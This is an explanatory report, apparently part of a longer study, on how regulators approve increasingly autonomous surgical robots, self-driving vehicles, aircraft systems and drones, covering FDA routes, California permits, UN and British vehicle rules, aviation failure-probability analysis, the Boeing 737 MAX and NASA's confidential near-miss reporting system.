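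The maker of the Artas iX, the level 3 hair-transplant robot, advertises software that keeps learning new patterns. A significant change to a device after clearance normally requires a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers an alternative for devices with AI software. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews this plan with the original application, whichever of the three routes the device takes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each, though some modifications will still need one, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

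A change-control plan is a kind of stepwise delegation, since the FDA agrees in advance to a series of changes and the tests each must pass. It suits gradual improvements, such as recognizing tendons better. A change that removed the surgeon's approval of the surgical plan would be much harder to include, because it would alter the device's intended use as well as its performance.

### What route would a level 4 robot take?

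The published soft-tissue demonstration that comes closest to level 4, where the robot would choose the surgical plan itself, is from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a gallbladder-removal system with two layers of software. The upper layer selects the next step and outputs it as an instruction in words, including corrections when something has gone wrong. The lower layer turns each instruction into instrument movements. The team trained the system on 17 hours of video of operations on animal cadavers, with captions describing each step, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*.

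In the test, the robot had to carry out a sequence of 17 tasks lasting several minutes. It identified ducts and arteries, gripped them, placed clips and cut between the clips, according to The Robot Report. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human intervention. It was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results, Electronics360 reports.

These results are impressive for a task that requires continual adjustment, but they are far from evidence for clinical use. The researchers used gallbladders and livers already removed from pigs, so the robot did not have to cope with breathing or bleeding. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "routine help from humans". Kim, Chen and colleagues claim autonomy only for a step of the procedure. Eight successes are also weak evidence about rare failures, since a robot that failed 31 per cent of the time would still succeed eight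 times in a row about one time in 20. Axel Krieger, who led the research, compared the system to a car that can "navigate any road, in any condition", according to GDN Online, but the experiment supports a much narrower claim.

A company that developed such a system into a product could try the 510(k) route with the da Vinci as predicate, since the Johns Hopkins software ran on da Vinci hardware. The FDA would then have to ask whether the technical differences raise different questions of safety. They surely do, because the software would decide which tube is the artery, a decision the surgeon makes with the da Vinci. A De Novo request would be more plausible, provided the company could show that special controls were enough to keep the risk moderate. Otherwise, the robot would stay in class III and need premarket approval. The existing rules can therefore handle a level 4 robot even though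 they don't use autonomy levels.

The first De Novo decision on a level 4 robot would matter a great deal, because a robot authorised that way could become the predicate for the next one. A bone-milling robot might not need De Novo authorisation. FDA's *Product Classification* defines the orthopaedic type as carrying out movements "under user supervision", and a surgeon still supervises at LASR level 4. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a robot that selects its own cutting plan belongs to the same type as one that offers the surgeon a choice.

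The FDA has not said how it would decide whether to approve autonomous surgical robots. In *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the FDA still tells the public that a robotically-assisted device "is not actually a robot" because it needs direct human control. In September 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on what applications for robotically-assisted devices should contain (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The draft excludes autonomous systems, although some of its advice may apply to them (Medmarc, 2026, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*). The FDA held a separate workshop on 2 and 3 December to gather views on the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated robots. The programme also covered basic terminology. Another US health agency, ARPA-H, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years to develop autonomous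 surgical robots, including some for treating strokes.

### Should approval follow the level?

Lee and colleagues think approval should take more account of autonomy. They doubt that the surgeon's review will be a sufficient safeguard at higher levels, so they want benchmarks for each transition between levels. The FDA could use these benchmarks to define what counts as equivalent. They also report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 will fall into class III, which would require premarket approval. Manufacturers would then have to provide direct evidence instead of relying on a chain of predicates.

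European law already has a rule roughly like this. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, private organisations called notified bodies assess surgical robots before sale, and a device's class depends mainly on its purpose and how it acts on the body. But the regulation puts a treatment device in the highest class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. This rule could cover a robot that examines tissue and changes the operation accordingly, but probably not one that mills bone to a plan the surgeon has fixed beforehand.

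One argument against tying approval to levels of autonomy is cost. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that premarket approval could keep small companies out and leave specialties with small markets behind. They also raise the legal difficulty that a robot making its own decisions might count as practising medicine, which in the United States is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

Levels are also an unreliable basis for a legal category because sources assign them differently. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* counts bone milling by active robots as a level 4 action, along with laser eye surgery that has been routine for years. If level 4 meant class III, the manufacturer's costs would depend on which reading the FDA adopted, and companies would have a strong reason to understate their robots' autonomy.

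Some of the largest gaps in evidence are unrelated to autonomy. For example, surgeons use level 1 robots to remove cancers. The FDA cleared these robots for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate removal, on the basis of 30 days of follow-up. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* states that nobody has established how the robots affect survival or cancer recurrence. A rule based on autonomy levels would have set its easiest requirements for these robots.

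Autonomy would be better used as a reason to ask for more evidence within the existing approval routes. Whenever a robot takes over a decision that the surgeon made with the predicate device, the FDA could treat that as a different question of safety and ask for clinical data on that decision. Reviewers would have to agree only on what the surgeon no longer does, not on whether the robot is at level 3 or 4. Manufacturers would still have to pay for trials, but only for the part of the operation that the robot had taken over.

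## How automated driving is permitted

Road law makes more use of autonomy levels than medical device law does. In California, for example, a company needs a special permit to run a level 3, 4 or 5 feature on public roads, but not a level 2 feature. Even in road law, the level mainly determines which rules apply. Manufacturers must prove very different things under US federal law, California law, the United Nations vehicle rules that some countries follow, and British law.

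### Federal law in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. It writes safety standards for things like brakes, mirrors and crash protection, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA can later investigate a suspected defect and make the manufacturer recall the vehicles. None of the standards covers how well software drives, so a company that adds a level 4 system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no federal permission. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. Companies have tended to send general descriptions of their products, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

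This system lets companies deploy cars quickly, but some faults are discovered only on public roads. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed. No federal standard had required Waymo to show beforehand that its cars could handle a construction zone.

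Federal law is stricter about cars without a steering wheel or pedals, because the older standards assume that a person is driving. A manufacturer that wants to sell or commercially operate such a car may need an exemption. It can get one by showing, for example, that the car is at least as safe overall as cars that meet every standard. Under the process NHTSA has used since June 2025, described in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency grants the exemption together with an "operational authorization" that fits what the system can do at the time. This might allow only a small low-speed service in one area. The agency can then widen or tighten the authorization without reopening the exemption. This lets it delegate control in steps, but only for cars that don't meet an equipment standard. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received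 the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

NHTSA also wants to change the standards themselves so that fewer companies need exemptions. Its best-known proposal would drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that people can never drive. The agency published the proposal on 26 June 2026, though its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, could easily give the impression that the change was already final. NHTSA (2026) later extended the comment period to 26 August, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

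Under NHTSA's proposed brake standards, cars would still have to stop within the same distances. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that testers would measure the distance from the moment the software sends its braking command, instead of the moment a foot presses the pedal. The test would show that the car can stop on command, but not that the software would send the command when a child runs into the road.

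A second planned rule, which NHTSA announced in March 2026, is meant to deal with that by setting performance requirements for automated driving. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes the official plan, which is to identify "behavioral competencies" that a system must have and to test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The plan is still at the pre-rule stage, so there is no draft text yet. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends, but Sidley's lawyers doubt that they will.

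The work is slow partly because of self-certification. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, which requires fixed tests with clear results. It should be possible to write such a test for stopping behind a school bus. Construction zones are harder to test because cones, signs and workers are arranged differently each time, and a company could tune its software to the test layout.

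On the day it proposed the brake rule, NHTSA withdrew its January 2025 plan for a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Participating companies would have undergone independent assessment and reported more data in exchange for possible exemptions. Crowell & Moring report that industry groups thought the paperwork outweighed the benefits, while the National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join, which was probably right because a company that needs no approval has little reason to seek it.

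### California's three permits

States decide who may drive on their roads, and some use that power to decide whether a car may drive itself. California has the most detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the current version on 28 April 2026 and summarises it in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

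A manufacturer first gets a permit to test with a safety driver in the vehicle. It then applies to test without a driver, and finally to deploy the vehicle commercially. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. For the heavier vehicles, at least 200,000 of the million test miles must be in California.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. In the United States, there is about one road death per 80 million miles driven. A system 100 times as deadly as the average driver would still have a nearly 90% chance of completing 100,000 miles without a death. The test miles can reveal common problems, such as braking for no reason, but they provide almost no evidence about rare fatal crashes.

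Much therefore depends on the safety case, a document in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe. According to the law firm Covington, it must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to evaluate it. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must also notify the public and find that the manufacturer's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The regulations do not define "unreasonable", which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion. To run a robotaxi service, a company must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission.

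Each permit specifies an operating domain. When the DMV allowed Mercedes-Benz to deploy its level 3 Drive Pilot in 2023, it restricted the feature to certain highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles an hour. Under the 2026 rules, a manufacturer needs a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including changes to the automation level and the days of operation. Each modification has further mileage and safety-case requirements, so the DMV reviews new evidence before each extension.

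The system has a gap at level 2, where no permit is required. Because the manufacturer assigns the level, it has a large say in whether it needs a permit. In late 2020 Tesla told the DMV that its software for driving on city streets was a level 2 feature, since the driver had to supervise it constantly. That was reasonable under SAE's definitions, but it meant that ordinary customers could try out the software on public roads, while a company with trained safety drivers and a level 4 prototype needed a permit.

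California did not allow driverless heavy trucks until 2026. It issued the first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules allowing the trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

### How a company loses permission

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a safe fallback after a crash, but here it added to her injuries.

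The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so it was in effect back at the first stage. The DMV gave two main reasons. It considered the vehicles unsafe for public operation, and it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by showing officials a video that ended before the dragging.

Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise reported that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. The firm also reported that nobody had pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

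The case shows how much a regulator depends on what companies tell it. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. If nobody had told it, Cruise might have kept its permits while the DMV relied on an incomplete account of the crash.

Regulators can also withdraw only part of what they have permitted. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 regulations give the DMV explicit power to set limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, and to suspend or revoke a permit over an unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard".

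On 17 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an imminent hazard (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had again driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In a statement, Waymo referred to recent encounters on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*). The earlier recall had evidently not removed the problem everywhere. The order covered only freeways, which fits a fault seen in one part of the operating domain. Cruise's problems were harder to confine to one place because they included a dispute over whether the DMV could trust the company.

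### Type approval in Europe and beyond

Most of Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval. A manufacturer submits a type of vehicle to a national authority, which has it tested and issues a certificate before sale. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, the other participating countries accept that certificate for the regulations they apply. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the agreement.

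The first UN rule for level 3 was Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car stays in its lane and controls its own speed while the driver does something else but remains ready to take over. The original version allowed this only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour and on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

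To get approval, a manufacturer must pass track and road tests, let the authority audit its safety documents, and fit a system that checks whether the driver is available. When another car cuts in ahead, the automated system must avoid any crash that an attentive human driver could have avoided. The regulation models this driver as taking roughly a second to notice the danger and start braking. This gives the authority a clear standard for judging how the system handles cut-ins on one kind of road.

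An amendment to the regulation raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres an hour from January 2023 and allowed automatic lane changes. Manufacturers have raised speeds more slowly than the regulation allows. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour in December 2021 and up to 95 three years later. Even within the regulation's limit, Mercedes-Benz had to show that its system could work at each higher speed.

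Regulation 157 cannot cover robotaxis, because they have no driver to take over. The European Union adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, but at first allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted much broader rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the version under the 1958 agreement is Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries.

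UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out what manufacturers must do. They need an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the driving software, and evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also record safety data and keep monitoring the vehicles in use.

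Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the new rules "use-case agnostic". They set requirements for driving in general, whereas Regulation 157 describes a single feature and the roads it may use. One regulation can therefore cover both a city robotaxi and a motorway lorry. This generality also means assessors have to make more judgements, because no rule can list every hazard in every place.

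The new rules are not yet in force. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told AFP they would take effect in January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object.

The United States voted for an identical text under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals. The text will bind American manufacturers only if NHTSA adopts it as a US rule. That could be difficult, because US law requires standards to be stated in objective terms that a manufacturer can check for itself, and an auditor's opinion of a safety case is hard to express that way.

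### Britain's legal test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a self-driving test instead of levels of automation. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

A feature that needs constant supervision therefore fails the test, whatever its maker calls it. The threshold falls roughly between SAE levels 2 and 3. The maker's intention is enough to determine an SAE level, but in Britain the vehicle must also be capable of what its maker intends.

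The safety standard is less exact. The government must issue a statement of safety principles that aims for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. But nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so officials will have to decide how to measure the standard.

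The Act is clearest about who is responsible for the vehicle. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must be of good repute and in good financial standing. This company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test.

Some features need a person on board who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, but must respond to a request to take over. If a feature needs no such person, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Under a 2018 law, an injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

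The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt as a result. It is also an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could lead people to believe it can drive itself when it has no authorisation. Most of this is untested. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi and bus services before then.

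### What the approval attaches to

| Model | What the maker must show | What the approval attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The vehicle meets equipment and crash standards, by the maker's own certification | Nothing, unless the vehicle needs an exemption |
| California | Test miles, a safety case and the means to pay damages | One company's system, at a stated level and in a stated operating domain |
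| UN Regulation 157 | Passed tests, an audit and a check on the driver | A vehicle type with one level 3 feature, within limits set by the regulation |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Audited safety management, a safety case, tests and monitoring | A vehicle type and the uses its maker has made a case for |
| Britain (not yet fully in force) | The vehicle drives itself safely and legally, and the company is fit to answer for it | A feature in stated places and circumstances, and a named company |

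None of these systems grants permission based on a level alone. Regulators adjust the operating domain far more often than the level, as they did with Drive Pilot's permitted speed and Waymo's access to freeways. The domain is easier to check than the level because anyone can see whether a car is on a freeway.

An operating domain is less useful when the software changes. A robotaxi may receive new software many times a year, and an update can alter how it drives without changing its level or the roads it uses. Someone has to remain responsible for testing each version, which is a good reason to attach approval to a company as well. However, the company may not last as long as its cars. A robotaxi fleet can stop running, as Cruise's did, but a family that has paid for a self-driving feature could lose it if the company closes and no other will take on the responsibility.

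## How aviation approves automation and learns from near misses

Aviation regulators decide how much evidence an automated system needs mainly by what would happen if it failed. How much the system does without a pilot has little direct effect on the decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of airliner before it carries passengers, describes the usual method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Its examples include transponders, which airliners must have even though their failure may cause only minor trouble, and autopilots, which are optional even though their failure can be catastrophic.

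### From consequences to numbers

The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list each system's functions and work out what would happen if the system stopped or did the wrong thing. They put each failure condition into one of five classes. The class determines how often the failure may happen and how carefully the manufacturer must develop the software.

| Class | Worst effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
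|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Overloaded pilots, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

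The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough estimate made in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British officials certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted system faults to cause fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which gave each condition a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service.

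Nobody can confirm such a figure by test flying. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and how they are connected. They must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

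Suppose an electronic fault could make an autopilot push the nose down just before landing. The result would be catastrophic, so the manufacturer adds a separate monitor that disconnects the autopilot if it commands a dangerous descent. An accident now requires two failures, because the monitor must break unnoticed before the autopilot develops its fault.

If the autopilot fault occurs once in a million flight hours, the monitor may be broken for no more than a thousandth of the time:

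1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 per hour = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

If the monitor fails about once in 100,000 hours, it needs a check at least every 100 hours to keep the chance of an undetected failure within one in a thousand. If the autopilot fault were ten times as common, the checks would have to be ten times as frequent. The FAA prefers automatic checks, such as a test whenever the system is switched on, to checks by maintenance staff.

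Multiplying the failure probabilities of the autopilot and its monitor is valid only if the two fail independently. If they share a power supply or sensor, one fault could disable both, so the manufacturer also has to look for common causes of failure.

Software needs different treatment because a programming mistake is there from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined development process. The process must be stricter when a malfunction could do more harm. The usual standard is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA. The function in the autopilot example would get level A, the strictest.

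*Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway's NASA study of the standard's reasoning, lists 71 objectives that a developer must meet at level A, 69 at level B, 63 at level C and none at level E. Holloway judged that only 21 of the level A objectives bear directly on whether the software is correct. Another 36 give reasons for confidence in the assessment of correctness, such as how much of the code the tests have exercised, and the rest supply context.

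DO-178C also relies on a separate safety process, which Holloway and Graydon (2018) list among their main observations in *Explicate ’78*. Following the standard can give good grounds for believing that software meets its requirements, but the requirements may themselves be dangerous if the hazard assessment was wrong.

Finally, the manufacturer shows compliance by giving the FAA its analyses, supported where necessary by ground, simulator and flight tests. If the chance of a failure is calculated to be one in a billion but experience shows that the failure does happen, the FAA will not accept the calculation alone.

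### Drones: what is underneath

A drone has nobody on board, so the danger depends largely on what it might hit. Europe assesses drone flights of intermediate risk with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 and gives the details in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The aim is to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours. Mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft must stay below one per ten million hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and below one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them.

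The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. A drone up to one metre across that flies at up to 25 metres a second is in class 1 over ground closed to the public, class 5 over a typical suburb and class 7 over a dense crowd. A drone eight metres across with a top speed of 75 metres a second is in class 7 over the suburb. Each step up in class means roughly ten times the risk. The operator can lower the class by one or two with a well-proven parachute, or by flying when fewer people are about. If the class is still above 7, the operator must use the stricter rules for certified aircraft.

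The operator then assigns one of four air risk classes, based on factors such as altitude and distance from airports. The two results together determine an assurance level from I to VI. At each higher level, the limit on how often the operator may lose control of the drone is stricter, and the operator needs stronger evidence of meeting 17 safety objectives, which include design, maintenance and human error. At levels I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. At level IV, EASA verifies the design. At levels V and VI, the drone needs a full type certificate, as an airliner does.

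These six levels do not measure autonomy. EASA notes that some highly automated drones could fly without letting the remote pilot intervene, but this does not change the drone's ground or air risk class. Automation matters later, when the operator must show that it can keep the flight under control.

SORA also has an unusually exact operating domain. The operator defines the block of air in which the drone will normally fly, a margin around it for dealing with problems, and a buffer on the ground where a falling drone should land. If the drone leaves the outer margin, the operator has by definition lost control and must start emergency procedures, which is a clearer signal than most people supervising a robot or a car have.

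Two of SORA's limits matter for stepwise delegation. Operators cannot automatically count the good record of small, low-risk drones as evidence for riskier flights, so experience at one step does not by itself justify the next. SORA also covers only deaths among people not involved in the flight, and its numerical targets depend on a harm that people can count. EASA explains that authorities almost never miss a death, whereas damage to infrastructure is harder to define and needs a separate assessment.

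### Europe's plans for machine learning

Conventional assurance means breaking a system's purpose down into detailed requirements and checking the software against them. This is difficult with machine learning. A system that recognises runways in camera images learns from examples, and nobody can write a requirement for every combination of runway, light and weather. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) therefore treats the training data as part of the evidence. Developers would have to show how they selected and labelled the data, whether it represents the conditions in which the system will operate, and how the system copes with unusual inputs. They would also need a plan for detecting any decline in performance once the system is in use.

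EASA used autonomy levels to set the scope of its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover level 1 (assistance) and level 2 (human-AI teaming), but only for systems that learn from a set of labelled or unlabelled data. EASA deferred reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI, on which general-purpose agents are based.

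In June 2026 EASA published broader draft guidance for consultation. The draft adds level 3 (advanced automation), reinforcement learning and systems that follow explicit rules (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

None of this appears to be binding yet. In its September conference paper, EASA still called the 2025 rules a proposal. It did not mention a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. Companies can still get approval case by case. By 2023, EASA was using its earlier guidance in certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

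Even in these plans, the evidence a system needs depends on more than its autonomy level. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. If somebody independently checks every output of an AI tool, the tool may not need formal qualification. Considering reliance is a sensible way to include autonomy in a method based on consequences, because an unchecked error is more likely to have its full effect. However, this works only if people really do the checks, and EASA itself warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

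### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes showed how a method based on consequences can fail. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. Together they killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

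Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals from both a sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air and one measuring the force of the manoeuvre, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where moving the tail has less effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also stopped requiring the force signal. After that, a single faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS, and the system could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

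The hazard assessment did not reflect these changes. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The ban on single-point failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had put the enlarged function in that class. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

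Boeing justified the lower class by assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and stop it, as they would any other runaway movement of the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault. The test pilots therefore saw the tail move but did not face the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that came with it in the accidents. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of airline pilots' manuals.

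The software did broadly what Boeing had specified, but the requirement was dangerous. Some years before the crashes, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error, and MCAS is arguably not an exception. An autonomy scale would probably not have helped, because MCAS was a narrow function in an aircraft that the pilots were flying by hand, and most people would have put it near the bottom of any scale.

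Congress responded with a certification law in 2020. To implement part of the law, the FAA now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond. The agency tells manufacturers to update the hazard assessment as the design develops, to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and not to use pilots as a substitute for sound design.

The approval process still has a weakness in how it treats human error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and can deal with it without excessive work, the analysis may treat their response as successful. An engineer must justify a one-in-a-thousand chance that a monitor is broken, but the analysis can in effect treat the pilots as a perfect fallback. The specialists' judgement also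 does not easily account for pilots whose skill and attention have declined through long use of automation.

### Investigating accidents

Airlines must by law report accidents and certain serious incidents to an official investigator. In the United States this is the NTSB, which is independent of the FAA and can therefore criticise how the FAA certified an aircraft. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built can take part. Investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. American law supports this by barring the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

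Investigators can use data and voice recorders, wreckage, maintenance records and help from the manufacturer's engineers. They can often explain a single accident in great detail, which would be impossible from a short complaint in a database. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them.

The months between the two MAX crashes show why that matters. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared two sensors, activated only once each time both showed the nose too high, and could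 no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

The evening before the first crash, another crew had met the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely after using the cut-out switches to turn off the motor that moves the tail. The captain recorded the conflicting instrument readings in the maintenance log but not the continuous stall warning or the use of the switches. Indonesia's investigators listed this omission as a contributing factor in the crash, because neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the problem had been.

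### Confidential reports of near misses

The United States created a national system for reporting near misses after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

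The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish them, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with FAA funding.

Pilots send most of the reports, but air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can send them too. A report describes what happened and, ideally, why. The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip, which NASA stamps and returns as proof of filing. An analyst can phone the reporter with questions before NASA returns the strip. NASA also removes or generalises other details that could identify someone, such as the airline and the exact date.

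The FAA may not use the report itself against the person who filed it. It will also waive a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. It can still record that a violation took place. The protection from punishment does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or cases that show a lack of competence.

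Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read the reports, looking first for hazards that need quick action. NASA can alert the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport to hazards such as confusing runway markings, but it cannot order anyone to act. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, studies of particular problems, and a searchable database of selected reports. In recent years it has typically received around 100,000 reports a year, and the total since 1976 is more than two million.

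Report counts cannot show how often anything goes wrong. Suppose reports of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude rise from 500 to 1,000 in a year. The events may have doubled, or the share that pilots report may have risen from 10 to 20 per cent because an airline encouraged its crews to file reports. The offer of immunity also gives people more reason to report their own rule-breaking than to report a poorly designed display. NASA warns users that the reports are voluntary and unverified, and that counts can at best suggest a minimum number of events.

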